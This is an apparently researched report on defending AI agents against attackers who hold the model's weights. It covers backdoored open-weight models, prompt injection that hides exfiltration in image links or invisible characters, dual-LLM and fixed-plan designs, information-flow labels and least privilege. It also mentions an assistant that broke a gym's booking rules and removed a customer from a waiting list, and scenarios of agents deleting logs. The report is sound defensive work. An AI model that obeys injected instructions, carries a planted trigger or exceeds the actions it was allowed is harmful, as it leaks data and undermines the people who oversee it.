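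Procurement rules have focused on where a model comes from. According to Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, GSA drafted a contract clause in March 2026 that would require AI developed in the United States and ban foreign components. The clause would exclude GLM-5.2 and permit an American open-weight model, though a foreign intelligence service can download either one. If read strictly, the ban on foreign components would also exclude the Nemotron releases that descend from Qwen, but a contracting officer who checked only the publisher, an American company, would miss them.

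A rule about a model's origin addresses the real danger that a hostile developer has built something harmful into it. An adversary's knowledge of a model with nothing harmful built in is a separate danger.

### Known models and tampered models

A model is known if the adversary has a copy of it, and tampered with if someone has changed it without the agency's agreement. Either can be true without the other, and the two problems need largely different remedies.

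| | Known model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker did | Obtained the same files as the agency | Changed the files that the agency runs |
| How he attacks | Looks for wordings that work on the genuine model | Uses a trigger that he planted |
| What a valid signature shows | That his genuine copy matches the agency's | That nobody altered the files after the publisher signed them |
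| What the agency can do | Limit the damage a successful injection can cause | Replace the files with genuine ones |

Tampering with an open-weight model takes little money. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. In another experiment, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. The file format can also be dangerous, because developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run an attacker's program as soon as someone opens them.

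NVIDIA signs models that it distributes for businesses, so customers can check for unauthorized changes before deployment. But a signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the last publisher signed them. If a company fine-tuned a model that already contained a backdoor and then signed the result, the signature would still be valid. Cisco notes earlier research in which backdoors and other inherited traits remained after models were trained further and released under a new name.

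Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on open-weight models in October 2026, which Microsoft presents as a guide to managing their risks in businesses. The companies sort those risks into five categories and 30 types. As Help Net Security reports, they accept that openness alone doesn't determine a model's risk, and that organizations running open weights may have to supply protections a provider would otherwise handle. To guard against tampering, they say an organization should "establish provenance before behavior" by checking signatures before it tests anything, because testing how a file behaves doesn't establish what the file is. If a model comes without a signature, the organization should record its integrity as an open risk.

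NVIDIA and its partners also released a set of tests to measure these risks. Scale AI found that some of the risks had no public test, so it wrote tests for them. It paired each request that a model should refuse with a similar one that it should carry out, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Scale AI then trained Nemotron to do better on the tests. Such training helps against an attacker who has the old weights to the extent that it breaks the attacks he has prepared. If NVIDIA publishes the improved version, he can use it to develop new ones.

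The paper comes close to assuming that the adversary knows the deployed model when it gives advice on newly discovered weaknesses. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organizations to watch for new variants, misuse techniques and reported vulnerabilities, and to act promptly "because adversaries may act on the same information". This advice covers weaknesses that somebody has reported. An attacker who finds a new weakness in a downloaded copy of the model has no reason to report it, so the agency would have no report to watch for.

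Because retraining may be too slow, the companies also recommend layers of protection that an organization can change quickly. Some of these, such as access restrictions and human oversight, don't depend on keeping the model secret. Microsoft and NVIDIA plan further papers on the applications built around a model, where the port agency would have to put most of these protections.

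## Treating the model as an untrusted component

An attacker who can practice on a copy of the port assistant's model will probably find a wording that the model obeys. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers in that situation to treat models as "untrusted system components" and to assume that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output.

An untrusted component is a part of a system whose output the rest of the system treats as something an attacker may control. Web developers have long treated form entries this way, checking them before use even though most visitors are honest. Following NIST's advice, the port agency's application would also check commands from its own model. It would do so even though the agency chose the model and verified the publisher's signature, because a genuine model can still follow malicious instructions in a report.

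The advice doesn't mention stolen or published weights, but it still applies when an attacker has them. The designer asks what would happen if an attacker had written the model's output. The answer is the same whether the attacker found the right wording by luck, through a paid account, or by repeated trials on his own copy of the model. Having the weights makes malicious output more likely, but the designer has already assumed that it will occur.

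Industry advice had reached a similar position by 2024. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024) reports that the alliance, an industry association, told developers to assume that jailbreaks and prompt injection are always feasible and to keep authorization decisions outside the model.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has explained why a model's output should be treated as untrusted. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that experienced developers often misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack.

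SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the port agency has a web page where staff type the name of a port, and a program pastes that name into a query:

`SELECT * FROM inspections WHERE port = 'Dover'`

If someone types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a port name, the query selects every row in which the port is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole table. Developers prevent this with a parameterized query. The program sends the command with a blank for the name and sends the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command.

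A language model can't separate instructions from data the way a parameterized query does, because it receives both as one stream of tokens. David C points out that training the model to favor the operator's instructions, or marking which text came from outside, adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterized queries stop SQL injection.

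David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. He calls a language model "inherently confusable", which means that its operator can make attacks rarer and less damaging but can't rule them out. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

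David C therefore wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He borrows a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. While the port assistant was handling a stranger's report, it would have only the access the agency would give the stranger. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

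He also recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them, because an attacker's early failures may reveal the attack. If the attacker refines the attack on a private copy of the model, the log would mainly show failures caused by wrong guesses about details missing from the copy, such as a tool's name.

### The German and French principles

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published joint design principles for language-model systems in August 2025, according to ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications*. They based the principles on zero trust and treat the language model itself as untrusted, along with users and devices. BSI's version of zero trust is based on giving every entity in a system minimal rights, according to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*.

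The French and German agencies reason much as NIST does. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports their view that, because of prompt injection, nobody should blindly trust the outputs or automated actions of a system that may be compromised. The article mistakes ANSSI for the French data protection authority.

Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a Colombian university's database of AI policies, lists six principles:

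- authentication and authorization;
- restrictions on input and output;
- sandboxing;
- monitoring, reporting and controlling;
- threat intelligence;
- awareness.

Authorization, output restrictions and sandboxing can limit the effects of any output, however the attacker obtained it. Threat intelligence helps mainly with attacks that someone has already noticed. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary of the paper, also recommends making the system's decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. The two agencies concede that "residual risks may remain" even in a system that follows every principle.

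BSI has also written a guide to countering evasion attacks (inputs that make a model misbehave) for companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained language model. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* lists secure prompts, filters, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies among the guide's measures, which make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity. BSI warns that no single measure is "bullet proof", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

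BSI and ANSSI don't prescribe particular technologies, so an agency that accepts their principles still needs a design. David C refers readers to two papers from 2025. One, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents a design called CaMeL. The other, by some of the same researchers, compares simpler designs.

### Checking output against a fixed format

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six designs gives up some of the agent's abilities.

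The action selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as displaying the latest report on a port, and never reads the result. Because the model doesn't see the report, nothing in it can influence the model, but the assistant can't summarize the report either.

A less restrictive design lets a model read the report but accepts its answer only in a fixed format. To sort incoming reports, for example, the agency could require the model to return one of 40 ports, one of 6 topics and an urgency from 1 to 5, and have the application discard anything else. That leaves 40 × 6 × 5 = 1,200 acceptable answers. Even an attacker who has the weights and completely controls the model can only choose among these answers, which gives him about 10 bits of influence (log₂ 1,200), too few for an email address or an instruction.

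Reading each report in a separate run also keeps one hostile report from affecting the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern map-reduce and illustrate it with an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate run of the model checks whether each file is an invoice and answers only yes or no. An attacker can still get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by submitting an invoice.

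Summaries are harder to constrain because the analysts want ordinary prose. The application can still limit their length and reject links, images and unusual characters. An injection can make the model hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, or in the web address of an image, which the analyst's software sends to the attacker's server when it tries to display the image. Banning images and invisible characters blocks both methods, whatever wording the attacker used. But a summary that passes every check can still contain a false statement or an unwise request to a colleague.

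### Separating the reader from the planner

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, an arrangement known as the dual LLM pattern (LLM stands for large language model). A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but it never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between them. On the port assistant, the analyst's request would go through these steps:

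1. The privileged model receives the system prompt and the analyst's request for a summary and a note to colleagues.
2. It asks for the report. The orchestrator fetches the file and stores it under the name REPORT, without showing the privileged model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of REPORT. The quarantined model reads the report and writes one, which the orchestrator stores as SUMMARY.
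4. The privileged model asks for a draft email to the analyst's colleagues with SUMMARY as its body. The orchestrator inserts the text.

The hostile paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the paragraph's instructions, it can't search for the inspection schedule or add a recipient, because it can only write text. That text could still contain a new injection meant for a colleague's assistant, a risk of this design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention. If the orchestrator had also given the quarantined model confidential files to summarize, the injection could make it include parts of them in the email.

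The two models can be copies of the same published file. An attacker who has downloaded that file knows both models completely, but he still cannot get text into the privileged model's input.

### Fixing the plan before the text arrives

In a related design, the assistant commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. The plan can be a short computer program, which is the approach Debenedetti and colleagues took in CaMeL. For the port request, the model might write something like this:

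```
report  = fetch("new port security report")
ports   = reader("which ports does it cover?", report, PORT_LIST)
earlier = search("published reports", ports)
body    = reader("summarize these", report, earlier)
draft_email(colleagues, body)
```

Here `reader` is a quarantined model, and in the second line it must choose from a fixed list of ports. The recipients come from the analyst's request, and the search covers only published reports. The hostile paragraph names another recipient and a different file, but the program uses neither name. The attacker can still make `reader` pick the wrong port, so that the search returns the wrong earlier reports, and can change the body of the email.

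*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse, distinguishes influence over the control flow (which actions run and in what order) from influence over the data flow (the values that go into those actions). A fixed plan protects only the control flow.

How much an agency loses by fixing the plan depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The plan must still be flexible, since a request like "Notify my regular collaborators" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant hasn't yet identified. The researchers expect a greater loss for an agent that queries databases, because it can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs more data. The port assistant would have the same problem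 if its first search found nothing.

Some requests also let an attacker influence the assistant's actions without changing the plan. If the analyst asks the assistant to send the report's author whatever information the author wants, the plan properly includes searching the analyst's email and replying to the author. An injection can then influence what the assistant searches for and what it sends.

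Other tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If an analyst asks the assistant to carry out the steps in an attached checklist, the actions are in the untrusted text. Rules are also hard to deploy for agents that click on a screen. A rule about sending email is easy to write, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

### Tracking where data came from

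CaMeL adds a further protection, which computer scientists call information-flow control. The application attaches labels to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before it carries out a sensitive action. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result inherits labels from both:

sources(a + b) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

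The combined text keeps the sources of all its parts, and only people who may read both parts may read it. Suppose only six people in the inspection office may see the inspection schedule, while anyone may see the hostile report. If an injection gets both into one email, the application allows the email to be addressed only to those six.

Because the label depends on which files were in the model's context when it wrote the text, the check also catches paraphrases that a search for lines from the schedule would miss.

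*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) says that CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, both separate two models and use this kind of tracking. It notes that both reported strong results on AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI adapted for its hijacking experiments, but criticizes them for making that separation a fixed part of their architecture. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents a looser arrangement in which the model that reads outside text may also use tools, but the labels on what it has read restrict which ones.

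The main practical problem is that labels accumulate. Once the assistant's working text includes anything from the report, everything it writes afterward is labeled as partly from an untrusted source, so it can't use tools that are closed to such sources. *APPA* (2026) describes agents getting stuck partway through a task for this reason. It presents a system that inspects untrusted data in a separate, confined run, so that the main run doesn't acquire the label. The paper reports that the system completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of tasks in its tests, with no successful attacks observed in 1,320 protected episodes.

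That range somewhat overstates how much the protection impairs agents' work, because agents also fail at tasks when nothing restricts them. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, most of the system's failures without any security policy occurred because the model refused the task. The 1,320 episodes also don't show how well the system would withstand attackers who study its policies and look for gaps in them.

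An agency can recover some lost tasks by making exceptions, such as trusting a port's name if it is on the official list. Information-flow systems often relax their guarantees this way to stay usable, and *The LLMbda Calculus* advises reviewers to examine those relaxations. The exception for port names is fairly safe, but one for any summary under 100 words would let most injections through.

### Why the weights don't defeat a fixed rule

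The case for these designs against an attacker who has the weights rests on three premises:

1. The application carries out an action only if a rule outside the model permits it.
2. The rule's verdict depends only on the requested action and on records that the attacker can't change. It doesn't depend on any model's judgment.
3. The weights show the attacker which inputs make the model request which actions. They don't change the rule or the records.

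It follows that knowing the weights doesn't add anything to the list of actions that the application will carry out. If P is the set of permitted actions, then for any action a that the attacker brings about,

harm(a) ≤ max { harm(p) : p in P }

The worst action the system permits is the same whether or not an attacker has the model's weights, but an attacker who has them may bring it about more often. Suppose that action is saving a misleading draft, and a prompt injection by an attacker without the weights achieves this once in 500 attempts. Someone who has practiced on a copy of the model might succeed nearly every time. An agency that accepted the system because attacks rarely succeed would have to reconsider after the weights were stolen, but an agency that accepted it because it could tolerate a misleading draft would not.

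*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this argument for agents that fix their plan in advance. In the proof, the attacker chooses how the model behaves, including which texts it treats as instructions and when it obeys them. Someone with the weights can only search for inputs that trigger behavior the model already has. The result holds for every behavior the proof allows, so it covers any of those behaviors that person finds.

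One of Dongol's examples is an agent that looks up a private account number, reads an email and shows its user a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, which would send the number to the attacker's server. A monitor outside the model prevents this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol compares this protected agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in outside text. The protected agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two values of the user's data, some input to the reference agent would also let him distinguish them.

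The main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. If the agent loses its tools only after reading the email and then the secret, an injected command can send the secret before the tools are withdrawn. Withdrawing them after the email but before the secret is also too late, because the agent may have other private data in its memory from an earlier session.

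The theorem has conditions that a real system might not meet. Each injection has to be a single command, and the model has to obey injections on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's refusals. Every tool call has to go through the monitor, and the attacker must not be able to write to any source the agent trusts. A trusted calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders breaks this last condition. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes an agent delete files.

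The port assistant as first described doesn't qualify, because its model decides on each command as it goes. The agency would have to rebuild it around a fixed plan. The assistant would also lose some functions, since an agent that gives up its email tool once it reads a report can't email anyone about it. A monitor that refused every request would satisfy the theorem, as Dongol notes, so the agency has to measure separately whether the assistant still does its job.

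Relative security is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell anyone who guesses a secret code whether the guess is right. For any two codes, some guess would distinguish them, so the definition permits an injection that reveals the whole code at once. Dongol gives an example of this kind and formulates a stricter definition.

### When the filter is itself a model

If the agency replaced its fixed rules about email and used a second language model to judge whether each draft looked safe to send, the second premise would no longer hold, because the verdict would depend on how that model responds to text the attacker has influenced. An attacker with a copy of the second model could search for wordings that both models accept. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that such a filter makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to get past two models, but can't guarantee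 that every attack fails. The agency could keep the second model's weights secret, but its protection would then depend on secrecy again.

A model can do less harm if it can only choose from a list of permitted actions. In one example, a furniture shop's chatbot uses a model to match each customer's request to the closest one on a list of permitted requests, then carries out that match. An attacker can manipulate the matching, but the shop has put only harmless requests on the list, so the worst result is the wrong harmless action. If the shop instead asked a model whether each message was about furniture, a customer could ask about a sofa and something forbidden in the same message, and the model might let the whole message through.

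A rule can also have a hidden dependency on a model. If the agency used a language model to decide which files to label confidential, an attacker could defeat the rule that checks those labels by getting the model to mislabel a file, even though the rule itself is ordinary code. To find such dependencies, the agency would have to trace each record a rule uses back to the person or program that created it.

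### When a permitted answer is false

Suppose the author of the hostile report gives up on the inspection schedule and instead wants the agency to believe that a port passed its last inspection. He hides a paragraph in the report instructing the reader to say that it passed. The summary has the right format, goes to the right colleagues and contains nothing confidential, so every rule permits it. The argument from the three premises still holds, because the application did nothing forbidden, but the attacker has succeeded. Having a copy of the model to practice on would help him considerably.

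He could also have lied openly in his report, so an injection gives him more only if it changes what the assistant says about other documents. In the program above, one reader summarizes the new report together with the agency's earlier reports, so the hostile paragraph could make it misstate the agency's findings. Summarizing each document in a separate run, and naming the source beside each summary, would mostly limit him to misrepresenting his own report.

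The application can leave the model out when the agency already holds the facts. It can copy the inspection result directly from the agency's database into the email, so no wording in the report will alter it. It can't look up a judgment, such as whether the report's author seems reliable, because the agency has no record of it.

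## Least privilege and the limits of damage

A rule outside the model can keep a hostile report from triggering a forbidden action, but someone still has to decide what to forbid. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each user, program or agent only the access its current task requires. The port assistant, for example, could open the inspection schedule only during a task that required it.

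### How an application limits access

The agency first gives the assistant its own account, with cryptographic keys that no person or other program shares. The file server can then apply separate rules to the assistant's requests. If the assistant used an administrator's account instead, it would have all of the administrator's access, and the logs would show the administrator opening the files.

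A separate identity can make the assistant a confused deputy if it may read more than the person using it. To prevent this, the application should open a file only if it belongs to three sets at once:

permitted files = (files the analyst may read) ∩ (files the assistant may read) ∩ (files the task needs)

The files a task needs are the hardest to define. As with a fixed plan, the application must set the list of files before the model reads the report, using either the analyst's selection or a rule such as "reports on this port from the past two years".

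The assistant logs in to the file server with a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. A thief who steals a 90-day token can use it for up to 90 days, while one that expires with the task may work for only ten minutes. A short-lived token won't stop an injection that acts before it expires.

Network allowlists limit the assistant's server to a list of approved outside addresses. The entries need to be specific because anyone can open an account on a popular website, so permission to contact the whole site may let the assistant post files where the attacker can collect them.

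Some harmful actions will still be possible, but the agency can make many of them reversible. For example, it can keep deleted files in a recovery folder for 30 days and delay outgoing mail by ten minutes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put the customer back. The assistant seems to have done this without any attacker. The agency also can't reverse the disclosure of secrets, such as the inspection schedule, once an outsider has read them.

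### The damage when every attack succeeds

As a hypothetical example, suppose every hostile report takes full control of the model. An assistant that can read 12 files and save drafts but not send them could still do much less damage than one that can read 50,000 files and send mail freely.

| Invented example, manipulation certain | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Files the model can read | 50,000 | 12 |
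| Files that can leave with no person involved | 50,000 | 0 |
| Files that can leave if analysts approve every draft | 50,000 | 12 |
| Messages the attacker can cause | Any number, to any address, in the agency's name | Drafts that an analyst may or may not send |

The zero assumes that the draft window blocks images from outside addresses.

If p is the chance of manipulation, h the chance that the email goes out, and N the number of files within reach, the expected loss is at most

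p × h × N

With broad access, the expected loss is 1 × 1 × 50,000, or 50,000 files. With narrow access and an analyst who wrongly approves one hostile draft in ten, it is 1 × 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 files. If the agency kept the broad file access but required approval for each email, the expected loss would be 5,000 files, because there would be a one-in-ten chance of losing all 50,000 in a single approved message. If it limited the assistant to the files the analyst using it has rights to, say 8,000, but didn't require approval, the attacker could still get all 8,000.

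The agency could instead try to reduce p, the chance of manipulation, by buying a model that resists injection better. If the assistant can open 50,000 files, p would have to fall to 12/50,000, or about one in 4,200, to bring the expected loss down to 12 files. An attacker with a copy of the model can raise p again by practicing on it, but his copy doesn't affect how many files the assistant can open.

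A low file count can mislead because files differ in value. Suppose 40 of the 50,000 files would do serious harm if they leaked. Twelve files picked at random would include at least one of them only about 1 percent of the time, but the choice of files depends on the task, and a request about port security will tend to require security files. The agency therefore has to look at which 12 files the assistant gets. It also has to add up exposure across tasks, since 25 analysts who open the same hostile report with different sets of 12 files expose up to 300 files.

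### The joint guidance on AI agents

The most detailed official advice on limiting agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

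Read strictly, this advice rules out the port assistant once it can open the inspection schedule. But the agencies also explain how to handle high-impact actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records, so they evidently expect some organizations to go further than they advise.

They sort the risks into five categories and give an invented scenario for each.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
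|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure from the start | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old permission checks after an attacker compromises one of its components |
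| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept one another's false outputs and pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents share a task that goes wrong, and scattered logs hide which one erred |

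Least privilege would have prevented much of the damage in the first three scenarios. For example, the update agent needs to write to program files but not to the firewall logs. Least privilege helps less with accountability, though an investigator has fewer suspects if only two agents could have made a payment.

Many of the practices apply least privilege. The agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and to refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted register. They want operators to issue credentials for privileged actions only when an agent needs them, and to check authorization at every request instead of once at startup. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions. The agencies also suggest separate roles for agents that plan, read and act, similar to the separated models described earlier. In a follow-up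 notice dated 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organizations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent while it works.

The six agencies don't mention stolen weights or an attacker who has studied a copy of the model. For threat modeling, they refer readers to MITRE ATLAS, which includes full model access. Their lists mix measures that don't depend on how the model responds to text with measures that do, such as filters that look for malicious meaning, training on adversarial examples, and a second agent that checks tasks against policy.

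The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human for high stakes. Suppose a hostile message has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of three agents. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance of persuading all three is 1 in 1,000. If all three run the same model, whatever persuades one may persuade the others, and the chance could be close to 1 in 10. Someone with that model's weights could search for such a message in private. An organization that relies on approval from several agents should therefore at least run them on different models.

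### Guidance on tools, controls and machinery

Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between AI applications and the services they use. Anthropic released it in November 2024. It would let the port agency connect its assistant to a file search and a mail program without writing a separate connection for each. NSA's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, released on 20 May 2026, warns that the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed.

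The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most access control to whoever builds the software. Authorization is optional, and developers who use it rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The protocol doesn't require these tokens to expire. NSA describes a case involving a set of MCP tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in private and public repositories. Users had to give the tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so a malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

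An allowlist that named GitHub as a whole wouldn't have helped, because the private and public repositories are on the same site. Permission to read only one named repository, and write to none, would have helped. NSA therefore recommends sending outside connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox and keeping tools for public data, such as weather reports, apart from tools for sensitive data, such as health records. Servers that don't need model files shouldn't be able to reach them, which would also make the weights harder to steal.

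Federal agencies usually take their security measures from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of controls. NIST is writing overlays for AI, which select controls from that catalog and add instructions. In an annotated outline for the first overlay, NIST (2026) extends least privilege to machines, including AI agents. It suggests giving each program that trains, runs or monitors a model its own identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

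In the overlay's control on preventing exfiltration, NIST also repeats its taxonomy's point that leaked information about a model can lead to stronger attacks. The 2024 sheet leaves out this reason for secrecy, but a federal agency that adopted the overlay would find it in its control list.

The outline covers only predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, and NIST plans to publish the overlay for agents last. The work has also run late. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the newest draft after an update on 20 October 2026. An agency deploying an agent that autumn had to adapt the general catalog on its own.

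The main document for machinery is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December. The first of its four principles is to understand the risks of AI, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025). Others call for continuous model testing, oversight mechanisms and plans for AI incidents, according to NCSC-NZ. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that the risks include process models that drift over time and ways around safety procedures.

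Restoring a backup can't undo physical damage, such as that caused by a crane dropping a container, so limits on what the model can do matter more here than reversal. Suppose a model can set a pump's speed from 0 to 100, but only speeds between 40 and 60 are safe. A separate controller that refuses any setting outside the safe range keeps the pump within it, even if an attacker controls every number the model produces.

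### Human approval

The narrow assistant in the damage calculation relies on an analyst to read and approve each draft. This works well when what she is shown reveals the attack and she has time to check it. She would probably stop a draft with the inspection schedule attached and an unfamiliar address among the recipients. The attacker can't test attacks on her as he can on a copy of the model, but he can use the copy to find the wording that produces the most ordinary-looking email.

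An analyst can't catch an attack that the approval screen hides. If the screen shows the model's own description of what it is about to do, a manipulated model can describe a malicious email as a routine note to colleagues. The application should instead show the real recipients and attachments from its own records, and highlight any address the agency hasn't written to before.

People also approve too readily when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 drafts a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or about 67 minutes in total. If one draft in 10,000 is hostile, she'll see one about every 50 working days.

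Research on other tasks suggests that she may well miss it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt and colleagues, found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to a phone app's permission requests during installation. Neither study involved AI agents, so the percentages don't apply directly to the port agency, but its reviewers would also be looking for rare problems among routine requests.

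The agency could require careful review only for drafts going to a new outside address. If 5 of the 200 daily drafts meet that condition, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the agent could have it classify a harmful action as trivial. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

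NSA points out that after a user approves an MCP service, it can often gain new capabilities without further approval. Researchers demonstrated the problem with an add-on for WhatsApp. Their malicious service gave a harmless description at installation, switched to a hostile one after its second use, and got the application to expose the user's messages. To prevent this, an application can tie each approval to an exact version of the tool and an exact action, so that any change cancels the approval.

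A second reviewer helps only if the two can make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30 percent of hostile drafts, 9 percent get past both. If they look at the same misleading screen, the figure may stay close to 30 percent.

### When the harm comes from a wrong answer

Access limits do little against an attacker who only wants people to believe a false answer. Suppose a port authority uses an image classifier to pick out suspicious ships in aerial photographs. The classifier has no files, tools or network connection, so there is no access left to remove. A smuggler with a copy of the weights works out a pattern to paint on his deck that makes the classifier label his ship a fishing boat. The inspectors trust the label and do not search the ship.

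Intelligence summaries can cause the same kind of harm more subtly. If the port assistant summarizes 12 reports that the analyst is authorized to read, a hidden paragraph in one of them could make the model open with the evidence that the port is secure and mention the doubts only briefly at the end. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

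The damage in these cases depends on how people use the answer. If r is the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer without noticing the error, and s is the harm that follows, the expected harm is

p × r × s

Cutting the number of files from 50,000 to 12 changes neither r nor s. NIST's outline covers a use with the same structure, a model that scans résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. An applicant who manipulates the prediction gets an interview without gaining access to anything.

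People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a computer aid that was nearly always right did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events the aid failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. So r may be highest for a model that has performed well for months.

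The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources and having agents show where key parts of an answer came from. References make a false claim easier to catch, but they help less with a slanted summary, because the reader would have to notice what it leaves out or plays down.

The other source also has to be independent. The inspectors could compare the photograph with radar or with the ship's record of port visits, which paint on the deck can't change. A second copy of the classifier looking at the same photograph would add almost nothing. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check one another's outputs, but this has the same weakness if the agents share a model.

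Analysts could also check a random sample of summaries against the original reports. If they check 5 percent, they have a 5 percent chance of examining any one slanted summary. If an attacker slants 60 summaries, the chance of examining at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Random checks therefore work against a long campaign but usually miss a single well-timed attack. To catch a single attack, the agency would do better to have someone read the originals before using a summary to support an important decision, such as canceling an inspection.

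An organization can also limit what an answer can decide. The port authority might choose ships for inspection by its usual criteria and let the classifier add ships to the list but never remove any. The smuggler could then avoid only the inspections that the classifier would have added. This reduces s much as file permissions reduce N, though the authority loses the inspectors' time it hoped to save by skipping harmless ships.

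### What restriction costs

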